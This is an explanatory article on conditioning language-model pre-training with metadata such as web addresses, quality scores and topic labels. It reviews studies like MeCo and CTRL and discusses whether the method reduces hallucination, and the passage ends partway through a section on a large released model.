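# Conditioning language-model pre-training on document metadata, and whether it reduces hallucination

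## Why a document's origin matters to a language model

Metadata conditioning trains a language model to predict a document's text given metadata, which is information about the document that is not part of its text, such as its web address, date, country or a judgement of its reliability. Developers usually supply the metadata as a short prefix before the text. Ordinary pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large collection of documents, leaves metadata out. Researchers who include it have reported faster training and a model that users can steer. Some have also reported less hallucination, meaning fewer fluent statements that are false or have no basis in what the model learned or in its prompt. How plausible this last claim is depends a good deal on the type of hallucination.

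### Learning from bare text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

Training adjusts the model's internal weights to make the tokens that actually follow more probable. It does this by lowering the loss, which is the average of $-\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss (with natural logarithms). A perplexity of 6 means that the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it had to pick evenly among six, so lower is better. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so the penalty for giving a low probability to a superstition is the same as for giving a low probability to a theorem. Perplexity also doesn't track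 usefulness very closely. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, compared two models that had the same average score on ten tests but perplexities of 12.9 and 13.3.

Most pre-training text comes from Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages that records each page's address, but the model rarely sees that address. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) traces how web pages were turned into plain text for the large public corpora. It focuses on the loss of headings and layout, but information about provenance was lost too. C4, an early and widely used corpus, includes only lines that end in terminal punctuation. This rule removed headings and presumably most bylines and datelines, since few of them end in a full stop. The Pile's developers chose an extraction tool by looking at its output, while DCLM's developers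 chose theirs because it ran eight times faster than a rival of equal quality. A corpus may still list a domain beside each document, but Freeburg describes that label as something "the gradient never touches", because the weights are updated using the text alone. Gao and colleagues give the example of Apple's Tim Cook, who is the subject of both sober biographies and the meme "Tim doesn't cook anymore". Standard training treats the two as samples of the same kind.

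### The hidden source

A document's origin still leaves traces in its wording, and a model that predicts well has to make use of them. Write $s$ for the source. By the ordinary rules of probability,

$$p(x_i\mid x_{<i})=\sum_{s}p(x_i\mid x_{<i},s)\;p(s\mid x_{<i})$$

The first factor is the prediction one would make knowing the source. The second is the probability of that source given the text so far. When the source isn't stated, the best available prediction is the average of these predictions over all possible sources, weighted by how likely each source is. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula in this form, with Wikipedia and Reddit as the two sources.

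*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) used the same formula earlier, with a hidden "concept" in place of the source, to explain why a model can pick up a task from a few examples. The prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" looks like material from short biographies, so the weight moves to that concept and "Polish" becomes the most likely next word. The proof assumes a model that fits its training distribution exactly. A real network only approximates the left-hand side of the formula and need not compute the sum explicitly.

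In a toy example with invented figures, half of a corpus's documents come from Wikipedia and half from a joke forum, and a model must predict the word after "If you break a mirror, you get". On Wikipedia the next word is "shards" 70% of the time and "seven", as in seven years of bad luck, 5% of the time. On the forum it is "shards" 5% of the time and "seven" 80%. The opening appears three times as often on the forum as on Wikipedia, so any given occurrence comes from the forum with probability 0.75. With the source hidden, the probability of "seven" is $0.25\times0.05+0.75\times0.80=0.61$, and that of "shards" is $0.25\times0.70+0.75\times0.05=0.21$.

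| What the model has before it | "shards" | "seven" |
|---|---|---|
| The opening alone | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| The opening, with Wikipedia as stated source | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| The opening, with the joke forum as stated source | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The model has learned both continuations in every row, and only the weights differ. If the document is from Wikipedia and goes on with "shards", stating the source cuts the loss on that word from 1.55 to 0.36. Averaged over all text, the reduction equals the conditional mutual information $I(x_i;s\mid x_{<i})$, which is zero when the earlier words already identify the source (Castillo and colleagues derive the corresponding result for their own labels). A stated source should therefore matter most at the start of a document or in a short prompt. If a paragraph of encyclopedic prose came first and raised the probability of Wikipedia to 0.95, the chance of "seven"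 would be under 9% even without a label.

In real models, knowing a document's origin seems to improve prediction only slightly on average. *KoCo* (Li, Cai and Shen, 2026) reports a perplexity of 5.87 on unseen documents given the correct description of their source and type, and 6.04 when the description was random. Some of that gap may come from the random description making predictions worse, since the comparison did not include documents without a description.

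A second reason to state the source is that a model must otherwise infer it from the prompt. The weight it gives each possible source then depends on whoever writes the prompt, as Castillo and colleagues point out, and a few Reddit-like sentences can tip the model into writing like Reddit. A model that receives the source as an input doesn't need to infer it, but always having the label before it in training may give it less practice at doing so. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, on artificial text from formal grammars, that models trained with metadata inferred the hidden properties of a text less accurately from short prompts.

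### Four kinds of error

People use "hallucination" for several failures with different causes, and the mixture formula bears on some of them much more than on others.

**Imitative falsehoods** are false answers that have a high likelihood on the training text. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) coined the term in *TruthfulQA*. When they asked GPT-3 models what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest gave a true but useless reply, and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. They contrast this with an arithmetic error, in which GPT-3 gave 14812 for 1241 × 123 (the answer is 152,643) because it had not learned the training text well enough. Better learning should correct arithmetic errors but make imitative falsehoods more common. On their 817 questions, the largest models of 2021 were generally the least truthful. The best model was truthful on 58% of questions, compared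 with 94% for a person.

Misconceptions are the errors that metadata could most obviously reduce. If a misconception is common on forums and rare in reference works, naming a reference work as the source should suppress it, as it does in the table. This works only if the falsehood is unevenly spread, and some misconceptions are as common in newspapers and textbooks as anywhere else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) also note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, already reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A gain measured in a raw model may therefore be one that post-training would have produced anyway.

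**Facts from the wrong date or place** are answers that are true somewhere else or were once true. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) gives the example "When does the school year start?" A model will answer September, which is right for the United States but wrong for Australia, India or Japan. Its training data probably includes the other answers too, but the model gives the most common one.

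Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found related failures in recent commercial models. They described a scientist in a way that fitted two people, added a fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which was meant. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight model configurations, and models made many of these errors even when they correctly answered separate questions about the deciding facts. Their explanation is again a sum over hidden possibilities in which the more frequent one dominates, but their theorem assumes that frequency determines the choice between the two candidates.

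In theory, metadata should help most when competing answers differ by date or country, because the prefix gives the date or country that separates them. The benefit could be smaller in practice because the place where a page was published is often not the place it describes. A user who knows that the country matters can also write "in Australia" in the question, which leaves less for metadata to add.

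**Fabrications** are details a model invents when it never learned the fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has seen one at most once in training has little basis for an answer. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had earlier proved that a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text must get such facts wrong at roughly the rate at which they occur exactly once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays, even when every document in the corpus is accurate.

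A label probably cannot correct errors about facts the model has not learned, because in the mixture formula a prefix only reweights predictions the model has already learned. A prefix might even make invented facts more likely. Encyclopedia biographies nearly always give a date of birth, so a model writing in that style will give one even if it has not learned the correct date. Metadata might still reduce hallucination if labels during training help a model store more facts.

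**Misplaced confidence** concerns the probability that a model attaches to an answer. A model is well calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right: among the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are correct. The standard measure, expected calibration error, sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

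After pre-training, language models are fairly well calibrated, meaning that their confidence roughly matches how often they are right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model were 70% confident on questions it got right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence would reduce the loss, and training tends to find improvements that easy. Post-training undoes much of this calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models multiple-choice general-knowledge questions before and after post-training. Calibration error rose by about 0.16 on average, and in the worst case, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it rose from 0.06 to 0.42.

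Metadata could make a model's confidence more precise by letting it predict separately for each source instead of averaging across them. But metadata changes pre-training, and the large errors in confidence come from a later stage of training. Good calibration in pre-training also doesn't guarantee true answers. In the toy corpus, 61% of the documents that begin with the mirror sentence continue with "seven", so a model that gives "seven" a probability of 61% is perfectly calibrated as a predictor of text, even though the answer it rates most likely is false.

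### From control codes to reliability labels

Keskar, McCann and colleagues at Salesforce (2019) built *CTRL*, the first large model of this type, with 1.63 billion parameters trained on 140 GB of text. Each training sequence began with a "control code" $c$ that named its source, so the model learned $p(x_i\mid x_{<i},c)$. The sources included Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg books, Amazon reviews and individual Reddit forums. Given the prompt "A knife", the model continued with screaming and a spider under the code for horror stories, and with "is a tool and this one does the job well" under the code for reviews.

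Part of the corpus used full web addresses as codes, and a user could make up new ones. Given an invented CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, the model wrote about Bush when the address contained 2007, Obama for 2014 and Trump for 2018. The date selected the right period, but the model made up the details. For September 2007, it invented a meeting between Bush and Tony Blair, who had left office that June.

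Keskar and colleagues also used Bayes' rule, $p(c\mid x)\propto p(x\mid c)\,p(c)$, to rank the sources $c$ most likely to have produced a given sentence $x$. The top-ranked source for "Global warming is a lie" was a forum for simple explanations, but adding a full stop changed it to a forum for unpopular opinions. Contradictory claims were often attributed to the same sources, because people argue about a subject in the same places. Keskar and colleagues warned that the ranking measures association and cannot be used to judge truth. The same warning applies to prefixes used to request text from a trustworthy source.

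Later work changed what the label describes. In 2021 Dhingra and colleagues put dates before the text. In 2023 Korbak and colleagues marked passages as good or bad according to human preferences, and in 2025 Gao and colleagues returned to web domains to speed up pre-training in general. The labels in *KoCo* (2026) describe a document's source type, its content type and how long its information is likely to stay valid. No archive records these labels, so a separate language model, the tagger, assigns them after reading each document and its address. Their accuracy therefore depends on the tagger's judgement.

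## Adding the source address during training and removing it at the end

Common Crawl stores a web address with every page, so adding the address to training data doesn't require a tagger. Gao and colleagues used these addresses in a training method they named MeCo, for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". For most of pre-training, the model trains on documents with their web domain placed before the text. For the last stretch it trains on text alone, so that it also works on prompts without an address.

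### The recipe

Take the Wikipedia page on Bill Gates. Its full address is en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates, of which MeCo keeps only the domain, en.wikipedia.org. During the first 90% of training, the model would read the page in this form (the sentence is only an illustration):

```
URL: en.wikipedia.org

Bill Gates is an American businessman who co-founded Microsoft.
```

The last 10% is the cooldown. There the model would read the same page as bare text:

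```
Bill Gates is an American businessman who co-founded Microsoft.
```

In the main experiments, no page appears both with and without its source address, because the cooldown uses a part of the corpus not used earlier in training.

Let $c$ be the prefix, including the word "URL", and let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the tokens of the document. The losses in the two stages are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{metadata}}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid c,x_{<i}),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cooldown}}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

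Neither sum has a term for predicting the address $c$. A loss over the whole string would also include $-\log p(c)$, the penalty for failing to predict the address. Loss masking leaves this term out. Gao and colleagues used it because including the term slightly lowered test scores in their preliminary runs. They don't explain why, but perhaps the term would mostly add noise because a model can't predict which site a random page comes from before seeing its text.

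A masked address is still available to the model. Through attention, which lets a model draw on earlier tokens, the address can influence the prediction of every word in the document, and training adjusts the weights that use it.

The cooldown continues the same training run from its last checkpoint, keeping the optimizer state and the learning-rate schedule, which controls how far each step moves the weights. In Gao and colleagues' schedule, the rate has fallen to about an eighth of its peak when the cooldown begins, so the model adapts to bare text in fairly small steps.

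Developers usually pack several documents into one long training sequence, here of 8,192 tokens, which lets a model attend from one document to an unrelated one before it. Gao and colleagues blocked this in all their models, which reduced MeCo's advantage over the standard model from 1.6 points to 1.0. The block raised the standard model's average test score from 55.0% to 55.7% but barely changed MeCo's, which went from 56.6% to 56.7%. The researchers suggest that the addresses already help a model handle unrelated documents in the same sequence.

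### Test scores

The main experiment used models with 1.6 billion parameters, each trained on 160 billion tokens of DCLM, a corpus of web text already filtered for quality. Each run takes about two days on 32 H100 GPUs. Each model was then tested on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, with five solved examples before each question and no source address.

Standard training gave an average of 55.7% and MeCo 56.7%. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, which is the basis for the claim that MeCo saves 33% of the data. Perplexity was 13.3 for MeCo and 13.2 for the standard model trained on the same amount of text, so MeCo did not improve prediction of unlabelled text in general.

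Gao and colleagues also tried stricter filtering, keeping the top 70% of documents according to a quality classifier. That gave 56.0%, but DCLM's developers had already used the same classifier to build the corpus, so there was probably little left to gain from it.

| Parameters | Corpus | Tokens (billions) | Standard | MeCo | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM | 160 | 51.5 | 51.7 | 0.2 |
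| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 160 | 55.7 | 56.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 billion | DCLM | 160 | 59.2 | 59.8 | 0.6 |
| 8 billion | DCLM | 80 | 57.8 | 58.4 | 0.6 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 160 | 53.2 | 54.0 | 0.8 |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 160 | 50.5 | 51.6 | 1.1 |

MeCo performed better in all six settings, which would happen about one time in 64 if it made no difference. Gao and colleagues see a tendency for larger models to gain more, but this depends on the weak result at 600 million parameters. The gain is smaller above 1.6 billion parameters, although the 8-billion-parameter model was also trained on half as much text and with a lower learning rate.

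The averages conceal a good deal of movement in both directions. This is the change in points on nine of the tests, all for models trained on DCLM (the tenth is TruthfulQA):

| Test | Subject | 1.6B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | elementary science facts | +5.2 | +2.8 | +3.8 |
| ARC-Easy | school science, easier questions | +0.6 | +1.8 | +3.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science, harder questions | +1.4 | +0.2 | −1.2 |
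| CommonsenseQA | everyday concepts | −1.0 | +5.0 | +2.8 |
| MMLU | exams in many academic subjects | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| WinoGrande | what a pronoun refers to | +2.2 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| HellaSwag | how a passage continues | +0.6 | −0.5 | −1.6 |
| PIQA | practical physical tasks | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Social IQA | social situations | −1.6 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

At 8 billion parameters, scores fell on five of the nine tests. Social IQA scores fell at all three model sizes. Only OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy, which both cover elementary science, improved in all six settings. Scores on MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge in the set, hardly changed, and the largest gain was 0.9 points, on C4.

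In the main experiment, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA account for 85% of the rise in the average score, and the other eight tests gained about 0.2 points each. The standard model's OpenBookQA score also fluctuated during training, from 50.2% after 48 billion tokens to 44.2% after 128 billion and 46.0% at the end, so some of MeCo's 5.2-point lead on that test may be due to the standard model happening to score low at the end.

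Because pre-training is expensive, Gao and colleagues ran each setting once. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last 10% of the standard run on three different sets of data and got averages of 55.5%, 55.6% and 55.7%. The three runs share their first 90%, so this spread leaves out most of the variation between runs started from scratch. A one-point gain is still probably real, since MeCo led at every checkpoint from 32 billion tokens onward. Gaps of 0.2 or 0.3 points between variants of the method are weak evidence that one variant is better than another.

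The scores are indirect evidence about hallucination, because a model that chooses among listed answers cannot invent one. Better results on elementary science suggest that the model knows common facts somewhat better, but the flat MMLU scores don't suggest that it has learned many more facts overall.

### Why the address has to go

A model trained with source addresses from start to finish performs badly without them. Gao and colleagues' model averaged 50.3% on tests without addresses, 5.4 points below a model with standard training. Two tests account for about three quarters of the drop: CommonsenseQA fell from 64.8% to 37.2%, and ARC-Challenge fell from 42.7% to 28.8%, not far above guessing. PIQA and WinoGrande fell by only about 1.5 points each, so the model had not lost its general language ability.

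The mixture formula suggests one reason. This model learned $p(x_i\mid c,x_{<i})$, the prediction for a known source. An unlabelled prompt calls for an average over sources, which training never required. A more mundane possibility is that a prompt without a "URL:" line was unfamiliar, because every document the model had seen began with one. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

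Including some bare text, without source addresses, in training fixes the problem, and the exact amount and placement seem to matter less. When bare text made up 10% of training, mixing it in evenly gave 56.4%, compared with 56.7% when it all came at the end as a cooldown. A 20% cooldown gave 56.8% and a 30% cooldown gave 56.2%. Li and colleagues report that further training of the finished 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model on bare text lowered its scores, although restarting a finished run can lower scores by itself.

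Other work has not supported the preference for a cooldown over mixing. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, and could not reproduce MeCo's gain. With five solved examples in the prompt, MeCo and standard training both averaged 46.7% on nine tests. Without examples, MeCo averaged 46.2% and standard training 46.7%. Fan and colleagues suggest that differences in corpus, model and evaluation software may explain why they did not see the gain.

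Addresses did help in the same study when documents with and without them were mixed nine to one throughout training, again with loss masking. The five-example average rose to 47.8%, and the model matched the fully trained baseline after 60 billion tokens. These results from a second group support the idea that addresses speed up training, but they don't support MeCo's particular schedule. Fan and colleagues also point out that mixing lets developers stop at any checkpoint and have a model that works without metadata.

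### Labels without meaning

Gao and colleagues tested whether addresses help because their names are informative. A model may know from other text that Wikipedia is an encyclopedia, and "news" or "forum" in a domain hints at what follows. They replaced each domain with a random string such as 7dsjuj3a-olp0, using the same string for all pages from that domain, and the average was again 56.7%.

| Label during the first 90% of training | Average on the ten tests |
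|---|---|
| Full address | 56.8 |
| Domain (MeCo) | 56.7 |
| Random string for each domain | 56.7 |
| Topic written by another model | 56.6 |
| Domain for the most frequent 0.2% of domains, otherwise "unknown" | 56.4 |
| Domain for the most frequent 2% of domains, otherwise "unknown" | 56.3 |
| Ending only, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| No label | 55.7 |

The random strings carry no information except which documents belong together, and that appears to be enough. Grouping documents by topic instead of publisher worked about as well as using the domain. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model generated the topic labels, short phrases such as "technology leader biography", from the first 1,024 tokens of each document. Generating the labels took roughly 1,500 processor-hours, as much as pre-training the 1.6-billion-parameter model, so Gao and colleagues treat the method only as an analysis tool.

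They offer two explanations. The model might learn which groups contain more useful material and learn more from those. Or it might simply organise the corpus better, without distinguishing good groups from bad ones. The result with random strings fits both explanations, since a model could learn from the documents themselves that everything under a certain string reads like an encyclopedia. But it does show that the training gain doesn't depend on recognising a trusted name, so the extra point on the tests is not evidence that a MeCo model has learned to treat Wikipedia as more reliable than a joke forum.

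The gain also cannot come from picking the right source at test time, because the tests had no labels. It must come from what the weights retained from training, so labels may help a model store more facts.

The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. DCLM's documents come from a very wide range of domains. Wikipedia, the largest, supplies only 0.26% of them, and about 35% of the text comes from domains with fewer than roughly 100 documents. Gao and colleagues infer that these rare domains contribute to the gain, since labelling only the frequent ones gave a smaller gain. But labelling the top 0.2% of domains, which covers 42% of the text, did slightly better than labelling the top 2%, which covers 65%. If rare domains helped steadily, labelling the top 2% should have done better, so at least some of these differences are probably noise.

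Grouping may not be the whole explanation either. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (*Beyond URLs*, 2025) put the same five meaningless tokens before 90% of their training sequences. Identical tokens can't group anything, yet the average over three runs was 47.1%, compared with 46.7% for standard training and 47.7% with full addresses.

### Choosing a source in the prompt

Readable addresses do matter when a user wants to steer the model through conditional inference, which means putting a chosen prefix before the prompt. An invented address works only if the model can interpret the words in it, so users can't invent new sources for a model trained with random strings in place of addresses.

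Gao and colleagues made up a suitable domain for each of the ten tests, without trying alternatives. For example, they used www.factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA and www.socialskillsassessment.com for Social IQA. With five solved examples in the prompt, adding the domain raised MeCo's average from 56.7% to 57.2% and the standard model's from 55.7% to 55.8%. MeCo evidently still responded to domains after the cooldown. Its ARC-Easy score, however, fell from 75.7% to 74.2% when the prompt began with www.sciencestudyquiz.com.

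The effect was larger without solved examples. This comparison was between two real sites, the trivia site Fact Monster and 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive content.

| Prefix given to MeCo | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

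The 7.3-point gap on CommonsenseQA comes mostly from the gain with the trivia site's address; 4chan's address lowers the score only slightly. The paper's introduction attributes the six-point improvement over no prefix to the invented factquizmaster.com, but the detailed results show it for factmonster.com. The mixture formula would predict the larger effect on short prompts.

The Fact Monster prefix may improve answers only by signalling that a quiz is under way, rather than by pointing to a more reliable source. Fact Monster differs from 4chan in format as well as reliability, since a trivia site is full of questions followed by correct answers. Solved examples give the same signal, and on CommonsenseQA the prefix produced about two thirds of the gain from five solved examples, which raised the score to 63.8%. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the prefixes of two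 quiz sites, one accurate and one inaccurate.

With 4chan, a notoriously unreliable source, as the prefix, the model lost only 0.6 to 2.9 points. The source seems to make little difference on questions like these, which may have no popular wrong answer that is more common on disreputable sites. The experiment also didn't test a standard model with the same two prefixes, so it can't show how much of the effect depends on training with addresses.

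In their one test of harmful output, Gao and colleagues sampled 4,096 texts of 10 to 128 tokens from both MeCo and a standard model, once with no prompt and once after the prefix en.wikipedia.org. Detoxify, a classifier trained on nearly two million human-labelled comments, scored each text for toxicity. The prefix lowered the average score for both models, but more for MeCo. They report that MeCo with the Wikipedia prefix was several times less likely to produce toxic text than the standard model without it.

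The prefix was the only prompt, so it determined what kind of page the model would write, and encyclopedia articles seldom contain insults. The test didn't cover prompts that open with abusive text. A low toxicity score also doesn't show that a text is true, because Detoxify would give one to a polite falsehood.

All of these results come from raw pre-trained models working in English. Gao and colleagues did not study how metadata conditioning interacts with post-training, and Fan and colleagues leave open how useful it is there. Post-training might make conditional inference less useful, either by already providing most of what a trivia or Wikipedia prefix adds or by weakening the model's response to prefixes, since ordinary post-training does not reward attention to a web address.

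## Which metadata help, and where in the document to put them

A web address can suggest who published a page, how good it is likely to be and what it is about. Fan and colleagues tested which of these matter by repeating the training run from their address experiments and changing only the label attached to each document. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* concluded that only addresses speed up training. The follow-up, *Beyond URLs*, found that quality and topic labels also help if they are detailed enough, and that a label can be useful even at the end of a document, where the model has to predict it.

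### Addresses, quality scores and topics

Each training sequence began with the document's label between two special markers, except in a tenth of the text, where the markers had nothing between them. A control model trained with the markers but no labels did no better than a model trained the standard way, so the markers alone don't help.

The quality score comes with the FineWeb-Edu corpus and estimates how educational a page is. Llama 3 graded more than 400,000 pages from 0 to 5, and a small model learned to predict those grades. The corpus contains only pages whose scores round to 3 or above, so the whole-number score has three values. Fan and colleagues made a finer version by multiplying the unrounded score by ten, which gives values from 25 to 50. Neither version measures truth, so a well-organised lesson with false content could score highly.

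For topics, two classifiers assigned each document one of 24 subjects and one of 24 formats, such as "Health" and "Knowledge Article", giving 576 possible combinations. In the finer version, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model described the subject and format in a few words, without a fixed list of labels.

The table gives average scores on nine tests, with five solved examples in the prompt and no label. Standard training scored 46.7.

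| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, 3 values | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, 26 values | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 fixed combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |

Models trained with either the URL or the 26-value quality score placed before the text matched the fully trained standard model after 60 billion tokens. With freely worded topics, this took 80 billion. Fan and colleagues report the mean of three runs for every set-up that beat standard training.

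These gains are small, and they probably don't reflect much new factual knowledge. On MMLU, a broad exam where guessing would score 25%, the standard model scored 31.8%, and no label in the table raised that by more than 0.8 points. The largest gain from addresses was 3.1 points on ARC-Easy, an elementary-science test on which MeCo also improved.

### How much detail a label needs

Fan and colleagues conclude that fine granularity is what makes metadata effective. When placed before the text, detailed labels beat coarse ones by 0.7 points for quality and 0.6 for topics. But one test, CommonsenseQA, accounts for about two thirds of the quality gap and more than half of the topic gap. On the other eight tests, coarse quality labels average 47.3 and coarse topic labels 47.2, slightly above the 46.9 for standard training.

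CommonsenseQA scores also seem to be noisy. The control model with the empty slot scored 1.6 points below the standard model on that test, although it had no label to explain the difference. Only set-ups that beat standard training received extra runs, so a coarse label that scored low by chance in its first run would not have been retested. The evidence therefore favours detailed labels but doesn't show that coarse ones are useless.

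The number of distinct labels can't fully explain the results either, since 26 quality values helped and 576 combinations of topic and format did not. It may matter more whether a label adds information that isn't soon clear from the text. A page's subject is usually clear after a sentence or two, while its quality may take longer to judge.

Fan and colleagues also tested parts of the address separately. The average test score was 46.6 with only the opening "https://", 47.2 with the domain, 46.9 with the rest of the address, and 47.7 with the full address. Gao and colleagues, however, found almost no difference between domains and full addresses. The part after the domain often summarizes the page. For example, an address ending in "/wiki/Metadata" contains a word that will probably appear on the page, and the model can copy it. With this part alone, training loss fell almost as fast as with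 the full address, but test scores barely improved.

A faster drop in training loss can therefore overstate what a model has learned. So can savings measured in perplexity, such as those Mukherjee and colleagues report for models trained with provenance metadata.

Adding more labels did not increase the gain. A model given both the address and the 26-value quality score learned faster at first but finished about level with standard training. In the earlier experiments, adding the three-value score to the address lowered the average from 47.8 to 46.1. Fan and colleagues suggest that the labels conflict, because the groups a model infers from addresses may not match the predefined ones. Another possibility is that a prefix with more labels leaves the model less to work out from the text, which would hurt it on tests without labels.

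To see what the labels changed inside the model, Fan and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict a document's quality, topic or author from the model's internal activity, a technique called probing. The standard model gave the lowest accuracy on all three. Addresses and detailed quality scores worked best for quality, while addresses and freely worded topics worked best for authorship, which the researchers tested on articles by 13 *Guardian* writers. Representing quality more clearly could help a model favour better sources, but probing doesn't show that the model uses this information when it answers a question, and "quality" here still means educational value.

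Some of this structure can develop without any real metadata. In the experiment with five meaningless tokens, the model's attention to those tokens differed between synthetic documents of low, medium and high quality, but Fan and colleagues found no such pattern for topic or format. The tokens also improved scores, which is some evidence against the idea that labels must be detailed.

### Why topics helped in one experiment and not in another

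Gao and colleagues found that topic labels worked almost as well as web addresses, while *URLs Help, Topics Guide* found no benefit from them. The experiments differed in several ways, but *Beyond URLs* helps narrow down why their results differed.

| | Gao and colleagues | *URLs Help, Topics Guide* | *Beyond URLs* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic label | free, two or three words | 576 fixed combinations | free, two short phrases |
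| Who assigns it | 8-billion-parameter Llama | small classifiers | 8-billion-parameter Llama |
| Model size | 1.6 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Training text | 160 billion tokens of DCLM | 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu | 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu |
| Text without labels | last 10% | 10%, mixed in throughout | 10%, mixed in throughout |
| Gain over standard training | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

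Replacing the fixed categories with free-text descriptions raised the gain from zero to 0.6 points, with the same corpus, model and schedule. The type of label therefore probably explains most of the disagreement. However, the descriptions came from a large language model instead of small classifiers, so they may have been more accurate as well as more detailed.

The remaining difference between 0.6 and 0.9 is too small to explain with any confidence. Gao and colleagues' tests included OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, which accounted for most of MeCo's gain with web domains, but Fan and colleagues used neither.

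A summary of the document is an even more detailed label. In *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Vawda and colleagues (2026) placed a one-sentence summary, translated into French, Japanese, Hindi, Bengali or Swahili, before each English document. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model for each language on about 587 billion tokens. Average scores rose by 8.5 points in Japanese and by between 0.5 and 1.7 points in the other four languages.

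English scores hardly changed, even though the summaries described English documents. If a richer description generally helped a model learn from the text after it, English should have improved too. The gains more likely come from seeing the same content in two languages. In Hindi and Bengali, the gains depended on pairing each summary with its document; adding the summaries as separate documents was not enough. Writing the summaries took about 5,100 GPU-hours, compared with 3,200 for training one of the models.

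### Predicting the label instead of reading it

With the label in front, the loss is the same as in MeCo's first stage. Moving a label $c=(c_1,\dots,c_m)$ to the end of the document takes it out of the predictions of the text and adds a term for predicting the label itself. Leaving out constant factors, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{after}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(c_j\mid x,c_{<j})$$

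When the label comes after the document, the model can't use it to predict the document's words. The label affects the model only through the extra loss term for predicting it from the text, so masking that term would remove the whole effect. Fan and colleagues suggest that this extra task pushes the model to form a compact internal summary of the document.

With this arrangement, the model always predicts text without a label in front, so an unlabelled prompt matches its training. But users presumably lose conditional inference, since the model never learns to continue from a label.

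Freely worded topics worked equally well before or after the text, while addresses were much less useful after it. Perhaps too much of an address is arbitrary for a model to learn anything by predicting it. The best labels placed after the text matched standard training with 20% fewer tokens, while the best labels placed before it did so with 40% fewer. Putting the address before the text and the three-value quality score after it gave no improvement over the address alone.

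For quality scores the order reversed, and three values now did better than 26. Fan and colleagues think the model with 26 values focused too much on predicting the exact score, which it learned to do very accurately. Their probes partly support this, since that model represented quality slightly better and topics worse. But the gap in test scores comes entirely from Social IQA, where it scored 36.5% and the model with three values scored 40.6%. On the other eight tests both average 48.0.

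Castillo and colleagues combine conditioning and prediction. They divide documents into segments of roughly 256 tokens and label each using a vocabulary of 844 semantic features, which they derived from the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3. A separate network reads these features and passes them to the language model, but the language model cannot send information back. An extra loss term, with a weight of 0.1, trains the language model to predict the next segment's features. When a user supplies no features, the model uses its own predictions, so it doesn't need a stage of training without labels.

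### Metadata in a large released model

StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model of the same name, describes metadata prefixes at a much larger scale. The model has 196 billion parameters, uses 11 billion of them for each token, and was pre-trained on more than 17 trillion tokens. Each training example began with a readable line giving its content type (such as code, book, paper or web page), language, domain and source.

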